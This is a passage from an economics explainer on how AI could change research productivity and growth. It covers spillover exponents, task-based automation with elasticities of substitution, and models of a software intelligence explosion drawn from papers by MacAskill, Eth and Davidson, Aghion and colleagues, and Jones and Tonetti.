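A forecaster can look for this by dividing technology's growth rate by research input to the power λ and plotting the ratio against A on log scales. The points should form a straight line with a slope of φ − 1. A higher θ moves the line up without changing its slope, while a higher φ makes it flatter. Each doubling of A cuts the ratio by a factor of 8.6 if φ is −2.1, or 4.3 if φ is −1.1.

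This test is very slow for a whole economy, because technology growing by 1.29 percent a year takes 54 years to double. It is more practical in a field such as AI software, if technology there doubles every year or two. The forecaster still needs a good measure of research input, because if unrecorded work by AI systems grows along with A, the line will look flatter even though φ has not changed.

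Comparing fields is quicker but less reliable. If AI raises φ, it should help most in fields with a large stock of ideas. But those fields also tend to have the most data for training AI, so AI might just be a better tool there, with a higher θ. Following each field over time would help tell the two explanations apart, because the advantage from a higher φ should keep growing after the tool has stopped improving.

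Economists can also describe the same capability either way. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, a talk on joint work with Agrawal and McHale, still describes AI as a tool for searching through combinations, but now puts it in research productivity, which is the product of four factors, for generating questions, ideas and designs and for testing them. The talk uses Romer's equation, with φ at 1, so a lasting improvement in any factor has a growth effect. Oettl presents the equation as a framework, not an estimate of φ, so the talk is not evidence for a growth effect.

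### If AI hides useful knowledge or narrows research

AI could also weaken the link between old ideas and new ones. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, model research in which AI condenses existing knowledge and people then recombine the result. With too little condensed knowledge, people have few ideas to combine, and too much overwhelms them. Faster progress in AI eases this overload, but AI also filters out knowledge that would have proved valuable later. They give the example of the grooved surface that engineers designed for space shuttle runways, which later made highways safer.

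Over a middle range, which Mi and colleagues call the AI trap, the loss outweighs the relief, and faster AI progress makes each researcher less productive. Long-run growth still rises. In the model, it equals m/ν, where m is the growth rate of AI technology and ν describes how strongly the stock of knowledge expands as technology improves. If ν is 0.5, raising m from 0.5 to 1 percent a year lifts growth from 1 to 2 percent. Inside the trap, growth rises because more people move from production into research.

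This growth effect comes from AI that improves at a constant rate forever, with no explanation of what drives it to improve. The trap also depends on assuming that only people can create new ideas. If AI could recombine knowledge as well as condense it, the limits of the human brain would matter much less. Mi and colleagues do not estimate whether any real economy is in the trap.

Competition could narrow research even if AI hides no existing knowledge from researchers. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how different the ideas they combine are. Combining very different ideas succeeds less often but brings larger advances, and AI makes it easier relative to combining similar ones. However, a success of this kind also creates opportunities for rivals, who have AI too and can replace the innovator's product sooner. Firms may therefore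 return to safer combinations of similar ideas.

In the main simulation, firms combine the most distant ideas when AI does about 80 percent of research tasks. Above that share, they combine closer ones, but growth keeps rising because discoveries come more often. In another simulation, distant ideas bring larger advances and create more opportunities for rivals. The distance between ideas peaks when AI does about 25 percent of the tasks, and growth peaks at about 70 percent. Bazzichi and colleagues chose the simulations' settings to illustrate what can happen, so the percentages are not forecasts. If distant discoveries created no more opportunities for rivals than close ones, more AI would never push firms towards closer combinations.

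There is some evidence that AI has narrowed research. Oettl and Bazzichi and colleagues both cite a study by Hao and colleagues (2026) of 41 million natural science papers. Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't and receive 4.8 times as many citations. But the range of topics shrinks by 4.6 percent, and follow-on engagement falls by 22 percent. The decline in follow-on engagement matters most for φ, but it does not show that φ has fallen, since AI could help scientists learn more from each piece of earlier work. The scientists who adopted AI may also have already differed from the others.

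AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, seems to have broadened research instead. Bazzichi and colleagues cite Hill and Stein (2026), who found that basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased relative to research on proteins with known structures. AI trained on well-studied proteins drew scientists towards neglected ones. Whether this change in what they study raises φ depends on how much the new work helps with later discoveries.

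## What happens if AI adds researchers, once or without end?

AI can also do research itself, which adds to research input, R, without changing research productivity, θ, or the spillover exponent, φ. The effect on growth then depends on how the AI workforce changes over time. Labs could add AI researchers once or add more every year. Improvements in AI could also increase the number of AI researchers, since more efficient software gets more work out of the same chips.

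### Adding AI researchers once

Multiplying research input by m has the same effect on the level of technology as multiplying θ by m^λ. In the long run, technology is m^r times as high as it would have been, where r is the returns to research. With λ at 1 and φ at −2.1, as in the worked case for θ, r is 0.32, so a thousand times as much research input makes technology about nine times as high.

This assumes that the AI workforce keeps growing in step with the human one. Suppose instead AI matches the human research workforce on the first day and then stays the same size, while the number of human researchers keeps growing by 4 percent a year. Technology's growth rate still doubles at first, but AI's share of the work shrinks every year. Technology's lead over its old path peaks at 11 percent after 25 years and falls to 2 percent a century after the start. A fixed number of AI researchers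 permanently raises the level of technology only if the number of human researchers stops growing too.

### Adding more AI researchers every year

If the number of AI researchers grows at rate a, faster than the rate n for human researchers, AI eventually does nearly all the research and total research input also grows at rate a. Steady-state growth rises from λn/(1 − φ) to λa/(1 − φ). In the worked case, 40 percent annual growth in the number of AI researchers would raise it from 1.29 to 12.9 percent a year.

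The change can take a long time to show. If AI starts out doing 1 percent as much research as people do, total research input grows by only about 4.4 percent in the first year, and AI takes well over a decade to match the human research workforce.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that once AI research effort has caught up with human research effort, it would grow at least 25-fold a year at the rates of progress in early 2025. Their conservative scenario assumes that training runs stop getting bigger and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Each year, software still becomes 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power for running AI doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

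To estimate the effect on technology in general, MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ to 0.75 and φ to −1.4. A century of progress in ten years requires technology to grow ten times as fast as it does today. Research input must first jump 21.5-fold to reach that rate, then grow by 40 percent a year to sustain it as ideas get harder to find. By the end of the decade, research input is about 600 times its original level. The conservative scenario supplies far more than that. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would raise the level of technology about 50-fold, which is more than 300 years of progress at the present rate.

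Solving the equation exactly, with research effort rising smoothly, gives somewhat less favourable numbers. Achieving a century of technological progress in a decade then takes a 2,700-fold increase in research effort. The conservative scenario raises the level of technology about 33-fold, or 280 years ahead, which is still far more than a century.

The assumptions behind the equation matter more. Research needs laboratories and equipment as well as thought. If physical inputs have a weight of 0.3 in research and do not grow, the initial jump must be 3.7 times larger, and research effort must then grow 43 percent faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for such obstacles by requiring ten times as much research effort, and the conservative scenario still meets this requirement. They add that mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly even if drug trials did not, and that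 AI could put enormous effort into designing each physical experiment.

A harder problem is whether so many researchers could work at the same time. With λ at 0.75, every doubling of research effort multiplies the flow of ideas by 1.7, however many researchers there already are. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an alternative suggested by Philip Trammell, in which researchers do the easily divided tasks first and progress depends increasingly on experiments that must be done one after another. Growth then rises with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort makes growth only 13 times as fast, even before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. Growth would average about seven times today's rate over the decade, which would bring less than a century's worth of progress. The claim of several centuries' worth therefore depends on a value of λ that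 economists have only been able to estimate for far smaller changes in research effort.

The faster growth also lasts only as long as the AI workforce keeps expanding. In the exact solution for the conservative scenario, technology is growing by 50 percent a year at the end of the decade. If research effort then stayed constant, growth would halve within ten months, drop below 4 percent after ten years, and fall below today's rate after about 33 years. The centuries of progress already made would remain, leaving the level of technology permanently much higher.

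### Helping more researchers work in parallel

AI could also increase the effective scale of research by reducing duplicated work. In the second model of Almeida and colleagues, AI helps researchers test many ideas in parallel and abandon dead ends sooner. The crowding exponent, λ, therefore rises with AI knowledge, M:

growth rate of G = R^λ × G^(−β), where λ = ψ × ln M

G is general knowledge, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and ψ measures how much AI helps. If the number of researchers is constant and AI knowledge grows at rate m, growth settles at ψ × ln R × m/β. (The published version swaps the two growth rates, which would make growth faster when ideas are harder to find.) Growth rises without limit if the number of researchers also grows, and eventually falls toward zero if that number shrinks.

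Almeida and colleagues conclude that population growth determines whether the economy explodes or stagnates, and that AI determines only how far it is from either outcome. But the explosion comes from their assumption that λ can rise forever. Avoiding duplicated work cannot raise λ above 1, because doubling the number of researchers would then more than double their output. If λ stops at 1, growth settles at n/(1 − φ). With a starting λ of 0.75, AI could then raise steady-state growth by at most a third.

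### When better AI supplies the researchers

In the cases so far, the AI workforce grew for reasons outside the equation. In AI research, the technology that researchers are improving can also do the research. Let A be the level of AI software and C the computing power available for running AI researchers. If AI does all the research, then

R = A × C

Software that is twice as good provides twice as much research from the same chips. Putting this into the growth equation gives

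growth rate of A = θ × A^(φ + λ − 1) × C^λ

If computing power is fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side. As software improves, growth slows if φ + λ is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. The condition for acceleration is the same as λ > 1 − φ, or r > 1.

Software that is 1 percent better adds 1 percent to research input, which in the long run makes software another r percent better. If r is above 1, each round of improvement is larger than the one before.

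Trammell and Korinek find the same threshold in an economy where machines can do the research and their number grows with output. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a more general rule. Growth accelerates if the strengths of all the routes by which better technology affects the flow of new ideas add up to more than 1. Here the routes are the stock of ideas, with strength φ, and the AI workforce, with strength λ. They stress that these strengths can change, so growth can accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating.

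Feedback alone is therefore not enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier. It presumably helped Xerox's engineers develop the next copier, but that feedback loop faded almost at once.

The table shows how much r matters when computing power is fixed, assuming that λ is 1 and the first doubling of AI software takes a year.

| Software compared with the start | Years needed if r is 0.5 | Years needed if r is 1 | Years needed if r is 1.2 |
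|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 times | 7 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 32 times | 31 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 1,024 times | 1,023 | 10 | 6.3 |

Each doubling takes twice as long as the last when r is 0.5, but only 89 percent as long when r is 1.2. At 1.2, the equation reaches infinity after 9.2 years, though the first few doublings look much like ordinary exponential growth. A lower λ makes the acceleration gentler. With λ at 0.5 and r at 1.2, each doubling takes 94 percent as long as the last.

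### If computing power keeps growing

Labs are also buying more chips. Let computing power grow at a rate c. The growth rate of software then changes as follows:

proportional change in g per year = λc − (1 − φ − λ)g

If r is below 1, the second term acts as a drag, and growth settles where the two terms cancel:

g = λc / (1 − φ − λ)

Dividing the top and bottom by 1 − φ gives g = c × r/(1 − r). When r is 0.5, software eventually grows as fast as computing power. If better software did not add to the AI workforce, software would grow half as fast. This feedback multiplies the growth rate by 1/(1 − r), which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9.

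This is a growth effect, but it depends on a continuing supply of new chips. A single doubling of computing power has only a level effect. With r at 0.5, the additional AI researchers eventually make software 41 percent better. The better software provides more researchers, who improve it by another 19 percent, and so on until software is twice as good as it would have been.

When r is 1.2, the formula gives a negative number, which is meaningless because growth never settles at a steady rate. Software progress accelerates even without new chips, and growing computing power only makes it accelerate sooner.

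### How much research does better software provide?

The threshold of 1 assumes that research input rises in proportion to A. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a more flexible rule, in which a 1 percent rise in technology raises the research done by each unit of computing power by η percent. Under this rule, when AI does all the research, growth accelerates if η × r is above 1.

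The value of η depends partly on what A measures. Researchers often measure progress in AI software by how much less computing it takes to train a model to a given standard. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a rule of thumb that training has to become four times as efficient for a model of the same quality to cost half as much to run. If that were the only benefit, η would be 0.5 and r would have to exceed 2. But labs can also use more efficient training to make AI researchers smarter, and one brilliant researcher may be worth more than several average ones. This raises η by an amount that is hard to measure.

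### The case for a software intelligence explosion

The best-known argument that r could be high enough comes from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). They ask what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research while the amount of hardware stayed the same.

Their argument begins with a large addition of researchers. Training a leading AI system takes so much computing power that the same chips could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years many millions. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies employ thousands of people. Both estimates depend on each AI researcher needing little computing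 power. Forethought points out that if an AI had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's work, ten million copies would do no more work than a few thousand experts.

Eth and Davidson guess that the new workforce would cut the time AI software takes to double in efficiency from about six months to one or two months. If this were only a one-time addition of researchers, the faster growth would fade. Whether it lasts depends on how much the better software adds to the number of researchers. In their toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two researchers.

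If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. The work gets harder faster than the workforce grows, so growth slows toward zero. If the next doubling takes only three papers and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month, and so on. Research still gets harder, but efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. The dividing line is a doubling of the number of papers each time, which corresponds to an r of 1.

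Software could improve dramatically even if each doubling takes longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about 30-fold in less than a year. Eth and Davidson compare this with the recent yearly gain from better software and more hardware together. If r is instead 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

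These timings leave out crowding, which Eth and Davidson's guess about the first speed-up suggests would be severe. If a workforce a thousand times as large makes progress only three to six times as fast, λ is around 0.2. With r still at 3, each doubling would then take 91 percent as long as the last instead of 63 percent, and the model would reach infinity in 11 months instead of less than three. An explosion would still be possible with this much crowding, but there would be more time to notice it.

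Today's AI does not do all the research, so the loop is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capabilities with the ECI, a score from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional ECI point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9 percent since coding agents launched, and they think it has been rising.

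### Do AI researchers need more computing power for experiments?

AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and experiments use computing power. If the amount of hardware is fixed, a growing AI workforce might have to wait for chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates how easily AI companies can replace computing power with research labour. In their basic model, the two are good substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop the acceleration. In their alternative model, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, and labour can hardly replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu had little data on wages or on computing power for research, so they could not determine which model is right.

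The two models differ in whether better software reduces the compute a useful experiment needs. Eth and Davidson argue that it does. If a laptop could train a system as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that kind. The number of experiments would then rise with A, just as the number of AI researchers does, and the feedback would continue. But if only experiments near the size of the largest training run are informative, fixed hardware allows the same number of them each year, however good the software becomes. Research input would then stop growing, and the feedback would end.

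Many cases lie between these two. Suppose the AI workforce has a weight of 0.7 in research and the fixed number of experiments has a weight of 0.3. Growth then accelerates only if 0.7 × r is above 1, so r has to exceed 1.43, and an r of 1.2 would no longer be enough.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons why AI researchers could manage with less computing power. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth as much computing power. AI researchers could check each experiment for mistakes before running it and stop it as soon as the result was clear. They could also focus on improvements that need little computing, such as better prompts and better tools for existing models.

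Eth and Davidson also acknowledge a weakness in the historical evidence. Software improved while computing power was growing rapidly, so researchers could make the easy discoveries at each new scale. With fixed hardware, they would have to keep searching at the same scale, and ideas could run out faster. For these reasons, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both a fizzle and an explosion. Chan and colleagues also call the evidence on computing power mixed.

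### Would training runs take too long?

Training a leading AI system can take three months or more. If every new generation needed a training run that long, better AI researchers would still have to wait months for their successors, and progress could keep accelerating only if each generation brought a larger gain than the last.

Eth and Davidson reply that labs could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a lab could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger system. If each run took a third as long as the one before, an endless series of runs would take only three months in total. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. However, any efficiency used to shorten runs would not be available to make the AI researchers better.

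Labs can also improve a system after its main training run, without retraining it from scratch. Chan and colleagues agree that this could help, but they know of no direct evidence on how much the time needed for training would slow progress, or how much these workarounds could reduce the delay.

### How far could an explosion go?

Software cannot improve forever on fixed hardware, so r must eventually fall below 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a summary of later work on this question, Davidson gives a probability of about 60 percent that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten years into the same time.

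When r falls below 1, the acceleration ends. Suppose r is 1.2 for ten doublings and then drops to 0.5. Software improves about a thousandfold in 6.3 years, and then each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Such an explosion leaves software on a much higher path, but growth then depends again on how fast labs can add computing power.

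## What happens if AI can do only part of research?

The feedback from better software to more research is strongest when AI does all of the research. If people still do some of it, the result depends on how much their work limits what the machines can achieve. Economists analyse this by splitting research into many tasks, such as reading papers, writing code, running experiments and choosing the next question. Machines do some tasks and people do the rest, and research input, R, is the combined output of all the tasks.

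Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A faster computer helps only as far as more calculation can make up for a shortage of good decisions.

### Two tasks and the elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one research task can replace another. If one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, researchers do σ percent more of it relative to the other. Tasks are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

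Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks. Machines do an amount K of the first, and people do an amount L of the second. Then

R = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. The table shows how much total research rises if machines get better at their task while people do the same work as before.

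| σ | Machines do 10 times as much | Machines do 100 times as much | Machines do an unlimited amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.3 | 1.34 times | 1.35 times | 1.35 times |

When σ is 0.3, nearly all of the gain comes from the first tenfold improvement. After that, human work limits the pace of research, and better machines add almost nothing. When σ is 1, every further tenfold improvement still multiplies research by 3.2.

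### If machines can partly make up for people

In the Cobb-Douglas case, when machines do a share a of the tasks, research input is

R = K^a × L^(1 − a)

up to a constant. Machines differ from people in one way that matters for growth, which is that a richer economy can buy more of them. In this case machines always receive the share a of research spending. If the number of researchers grows at rate n and their wages rise with technology at rate g, spending on researchers grows by g + n, so the number of machines does too. Research input then grows by n + ag a year, and putting this into the steady-state condition gives

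g = λn / (1 − φ − λa)

One-time automation of a fixed share of research raises the growth rate for good, because faster growth pays for more machines, which bring more ideas and faster growth again.

The effect is modest with the numbers used so far (λ = 1, φ = −2.1 and 4 percent annual growth in the number of researchers). If machines take over half of research, steady-state growth rises from 1.29 percent to 4/2.6, or 1.54 percent. Actual growth rises slowly, so if research input does not jump on the first day, technology is only about 7 percent above its old path after 50 years.

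Growth becomes explosive if a × r is above 1, where a is the share of research that AI does and r is the returns to research. This is the same condition as λa being larger than 1 − φ. In the worked case r is 0.32, so even full automation of research is not enough, and growth settles at 1.90 percent. The same threshold applies to AI software, because better software supplies the machine researchers, but r may be higher there. AI would have to do more than 83 percent of the research if r is 1.2, and more than half if r is 2.

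Automating the rest of the economy lowers the threshold. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the work that introduced task models of research into the debate on AI, show this for an economy in which machines also do a share b of the tasks in ordinary production. If 1 percent more ideas directly raise output by 1 percent, output per person eventually rises by 1/(1 − b) percent, because some of the additional output goes into more machines. Growth is then explosive if

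a × r / (1 − b) is above 1

If half of research is automated and r is 0.32, that happens once machines do about 84 percent of ordinary production. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which φ is 0.5 and machines do half of the tasks in both research and production. Output then reaches infinity at a finite date if 1 percent more ideas directly raise output by more than half a percent. So in the Cobb-Douglas case, an explosion does not require machines to do everything.

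### How much more machinery does AI research use?

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, tried to measure how much AI raises a. Their growth formula is the Cobb-Douglas one above in different symbols. They prove that growth rises permanently if research comes to depend more on capital, as long as its dependence on scientists does not fall by more than that increase.

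American research has so far used little capital. In 2020, equipment and software made up about 6 percent of academic research spending in science and engineering, and about 15 percent in physics. Besiroglu and colleagues studied 151 deep learning systems for two standard computer vision tasks, published between 2012 and 2021. They estimated how much each system's performance depended on computing power and how much on the skill of the researchers who built it, which they inferred from publication records. The estimates imply that a competitive firm doing research with deep learning would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research.

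They calculate that if such methods spread across research, productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its average over the previous 70 years. This result depends heavily on the spillover exponent, φ. To illustrate the model, they set φ to 0.5 and the exponent on scientists' work to 0.4. Raising capital's share of research spending from 6 to 30 percent then almost doubles steady-state growth. With φ at −2.1 and everything else the same, growth rises by only about 41 percent.

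Most of that 41 percent comes from holding the exponent on scientists at 0.4 while the exponent on capital rises, which lifts their sum, λ, from 0.43 to 0.57. The feedback through investment accounts for less of it. If the exponent on scientists fell by as much as the exponent on capital rose, λ would not change, and growth would rise by about 3 percent, for instance from 1.29 to 1.33 percent a year. The measurement of capital intensity is useful evidence, although it covers only one field and ends in 2021. The doubling of growth requires a value of φ that the data for the whole economy do not support.

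A permanent rise in growth from a one-time change also requires σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and skill, to be 1, as in the Cobb-Douglas formula. Besiroglu and colleagues report that their results hold up under other elasticities, but the permanent rise does not.

### If the slowest task limits the rest

Aghion and colleagues consider a σ below 1 more natural. If σ were above 1, research could continue without people, and under fairly general conditions growth would explode as the economy added machines, even without further automation.

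With σ below 1, automating a fixed share of research once has only a level effect, unless φ is 1. As machines become plentiful, research input approaches

R = L × (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Research input no longer depends on the number of machines, so it again grows only as fast as the number of researchers. It is higher than before because people who used to do the automated tasks can move to the remaining ones, and because the automated tasks no longer limit research. If machines do half the tasks and σ is close to zero, only the first reason matters, and research input doubles. If σ is 0.3, it rises 2.7-fold. That is twice the 1.35 in the table for two tasks, which assumes that nobody moves between tasks.

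Using the same values for λ, φ and n as before, the two cases compare as follows.

| Share of research automated once | Steady-state growth if σ is 1 | Steady-state growth if σ is 0.3 | Final level of technology if σ is 0.3, compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 percent | 1.29 percent | the same |
| 50 percent | 1.54 percent | 1.29 percent | 1.4 times |
| 75 percent | 1.70 percent | 1.29 percent | 1.9 times |
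| 90 percent | 1.82 percent | 1.29 percent | 2.9 times |
| 99 percent | 1.90 percent | 1.29 percent | 8.3 times |

For a very long time, the level effects in the last column raise technology more than the growth effects in the second do. If σ is 0.3, automating half of research raises technology by 38 percent, and most of that gain comes within the first 50 years if machines are plentiful from the start. If σ is 1, the same automation adds a quarter of a percentage point to growth, which takes almost 130 years to produce an equal gain.

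The last column also rises steeply towards the bottom. Going from 90 to 99 percent automation improves technology more than going from zero to 90 percent, because each remaining task limits the gains from all the others. Jones therefore expects the large gains to come after machines have taken over the vast majority of tasks.

Aghion and colleagues connect this with Baumol's cost disease. Farming and manufacturing have improved faster than most services, and their share of the economy has shrunk because people spend relatively less on what becomes cheap. Aghion and colleagues write that growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In research, the share of spending that goes to machines would likewise fall as they got cheaper, unless they also took over new tasks.

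### If automation keeps advancing

Lasting gains are possible with σ below 1 if machines keep taking over more tasks. Let them take over a fraction x of the remaining tasks every year, so that people's share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. A given number of researchers then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and steady-state growth is

g = λ × (n + x/(1 − σ)) / (1 − φ)

With σ at 0.3 and x at 1 percent, growth in the worked case rises from 1.29 to 1.75 percent a year. This growth effect lasts only while automation continues. When x drops to zero, growth returns to 1.29 percent, but technology stays at a higher level than it would have reached without the automation.

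Aghion and colleagues note that such automation could sustain growth even with a constant number of researchers. That requires enough machines to do all the new work, which is easy if φ is above zero and much harder if it is −2.1. In the worked case, once x is above about 1.3 percent a year, there are too few machines to keep up, which limits growth to at most 1.90 percent, the rate for full automation. With a constant number of researchers, growth would fall toward zero.

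This ceiling assumes that machines never get better or cheaper. If each dollar bought 10 percent more machine work every year, the ceiling would be 6.7 percent, and reaching it would require automating about 12 percent of the remaining tasks each year. So a forecaster needs to know how fast machines improve as well as how fast they spread to new tasks.

In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues show that AI might also slow growth, or even end it, if some steps of innovation still need people. Rivals could use AI to displace new products so quickly that firms would stop paying people to develop them.

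### How weak links have shaped American growth

In the preliminary paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (March 2026), Jones and Tonetti use a task model to measure how much automation has contributed to growth in the United States. They set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to 0.3. They call the tasks weak links because, when σ is below 1, even an infinite amount of one task cannot replace another.

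In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task when machines become as cheap as people, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, as machines improve at the task faster than people would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at given tasks in American private business since 1950, and at least 9.5 points faster in the computer industry since 1987.

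Productivity growth has depended on machines taking over new tasks as well as getting better at old ones. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, but machines had improved just as quickly, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth. The machines would have become superb at a fixed set of tasks, while the remaining tasks held the economy back.

These figures depend on knowing which tasks machines did each year, but no official statistics record that. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over. By its estimates, the automated share in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement heroic. If automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points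 a year to 0.1. The historical result is therefore much less certain than the weak-link argument itself.

The value of σ is uncertain too. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Young (2025) of 0.4 to 0.5, but it measures how easily capital replaces labour in production, not how easily one research task makes up for another. Whitfill and Wu give two estimates of how well labour can replace computing power at AI companies. One suggests that the two are good substitutes, and the other suggests that they are not.

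Jones and Tonetti also give a rule for the immediate gain when AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of costs. Output rises to

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

times its old level. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so with σ at 0.3, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Unlimited output from tasks that now account for a third of the economy, roughly those a person could do remotely with a computer, would raise it by just under a fifth. Applied to a laboratory, the rule gives 35 percent more research if AI perfects tasks that take half the budget, and 2.7 times as much if it perfects nine tenths. It leaves people in their old jobs, so it understates the gain once they move to the tasks that remain.

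### Growth when research uses the same machines as everyone else

For the future, Jones and Tonetti add an equation for ideas, with λ at 1 and φ at −2. Ideas improve both people and machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which leads to more output and more research. They consider three possibilities for the very long run:

- If people always have to do some tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.
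- If machines can do everything after some date, growth explodes.
- If people's share of the tasks shrinks for ever without reaching zero, the outcome depends on how strong the feedback is.

For the third possibility they derive a threshold. Let 1 percent more ideas make people u percent better at a given task and machines v percent better, and let s now be the share of income that goes to machines in the long run. The total strength of the feedback is

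Φ = r × (u + v × s/(1 − s))

Growth stabilizes if Φ is below 1 and accelerates without limit if Φ is above 1. The fraction s/(1 − s) accounts for the extra machines that a richer economy builds.

If machines keep improving as they have in private business, Φ is about 0.95. Growth then rises permanently, reaching a steady state of 19 percent a year if population grows by 1 percent a year. But the economy approaches that rate so slowly that growth rises only from 2 to 2.5 percent by 2075. If all machines improved as quickly as those in the computer industry, Φ would be about 2, and incomes would become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people.

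A Φ of 0.95 is very close to the threshold of 1. Machines in the first calibration currently improve by about 4.1 percent a year, and a rate of about 4.4 percent would push Φ above 1, so the estimate is weak evidence about which side of the threshold the economy is on. Growth is also practically the same for the first 75 years under all three long-run possibilities, so a forecaster might not be able to tell from this century's data whether the economy was heading for 0.5 percent growth, 19 percent growth or an explosion.

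The model assumes that research uses the same mix of goods and services as the rest of the economy, and this simplification has a large effect on the speed it predicts. It means that machines cannot take over research any faster than they take over the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. In the model, such tasks hold back research as much as they hold back output, although a laboratory needs an electrician only occasionally.

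### When fields of research help one another

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) drop that simplification. Their model divides technology into sectors, each with its own research, and machines can take over research in one sector long before the others. Better technology in one sector also makes research in other sectors more productive. Software can help engineers design chips, for example, and better chips run more AI researchers.

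The model has two kinds of feedback. In technological feedback, research in one sector directly advances research in another. In economic feedback, research raises output, and a richer economy pays for more research. Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas, even if no single sector meets that condition by itself.

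A hypothetical example with two fields shows how this can happen. Suppose that each 1 percent improvement in software leads, through software research alone, to another 0.8 percent. The series 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on adds up to 5 percent, so growth does not explode through software alone. Suppose also that each 1 percent improvement in hardware leads to another 0.3 percent through hardware research alone, which adds up to about 1.43 percent.

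Now suppose the two fields affect each other, so that a 1 percent improvement in software raises hardware by 0.4 percent and a 1 percent improvement in hardware raises software by 0.5 percent. An initial 1 percent gain in software grows to 5 percent, which raises hardware by 2 percent. Hardware research turns that into 2.9 percent, which raises software by a further 1.4 percent. This is more than the original 1 percent, so each round is larger than the last and growth explodes.

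In general, if neither field explodes alone, the two explode together when the product of their cross-effects exceeds the product of the amounts by which each field's own feedback falls short of 1. In the example, the cross-effects multiply to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the shortfalls multiply to 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the two fields explode together. If software's own feedback were 0.95 instead of 0.8, its shortfall would be 0.05, and the fields would still explode together if the product of the cross-effects were a quarter as large.

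This helps explain why a little automation outside software could matter so much. In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, machines do all software research but only 5 percent of research in other sectors. The simulated values reach infinity within six years, although limits outside the model would stop the acceleration before then.

### Why the two papers reach such different results

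The two papers' algebra is compatible. Jones and Tonetti also get an explosion when machines do every task, and Davidson and colleagues also consider bottlenecks, reporting that their result still holds if automation advances fast enough. Bazzichi and colleagues identify that condition as the difference between the two papers.

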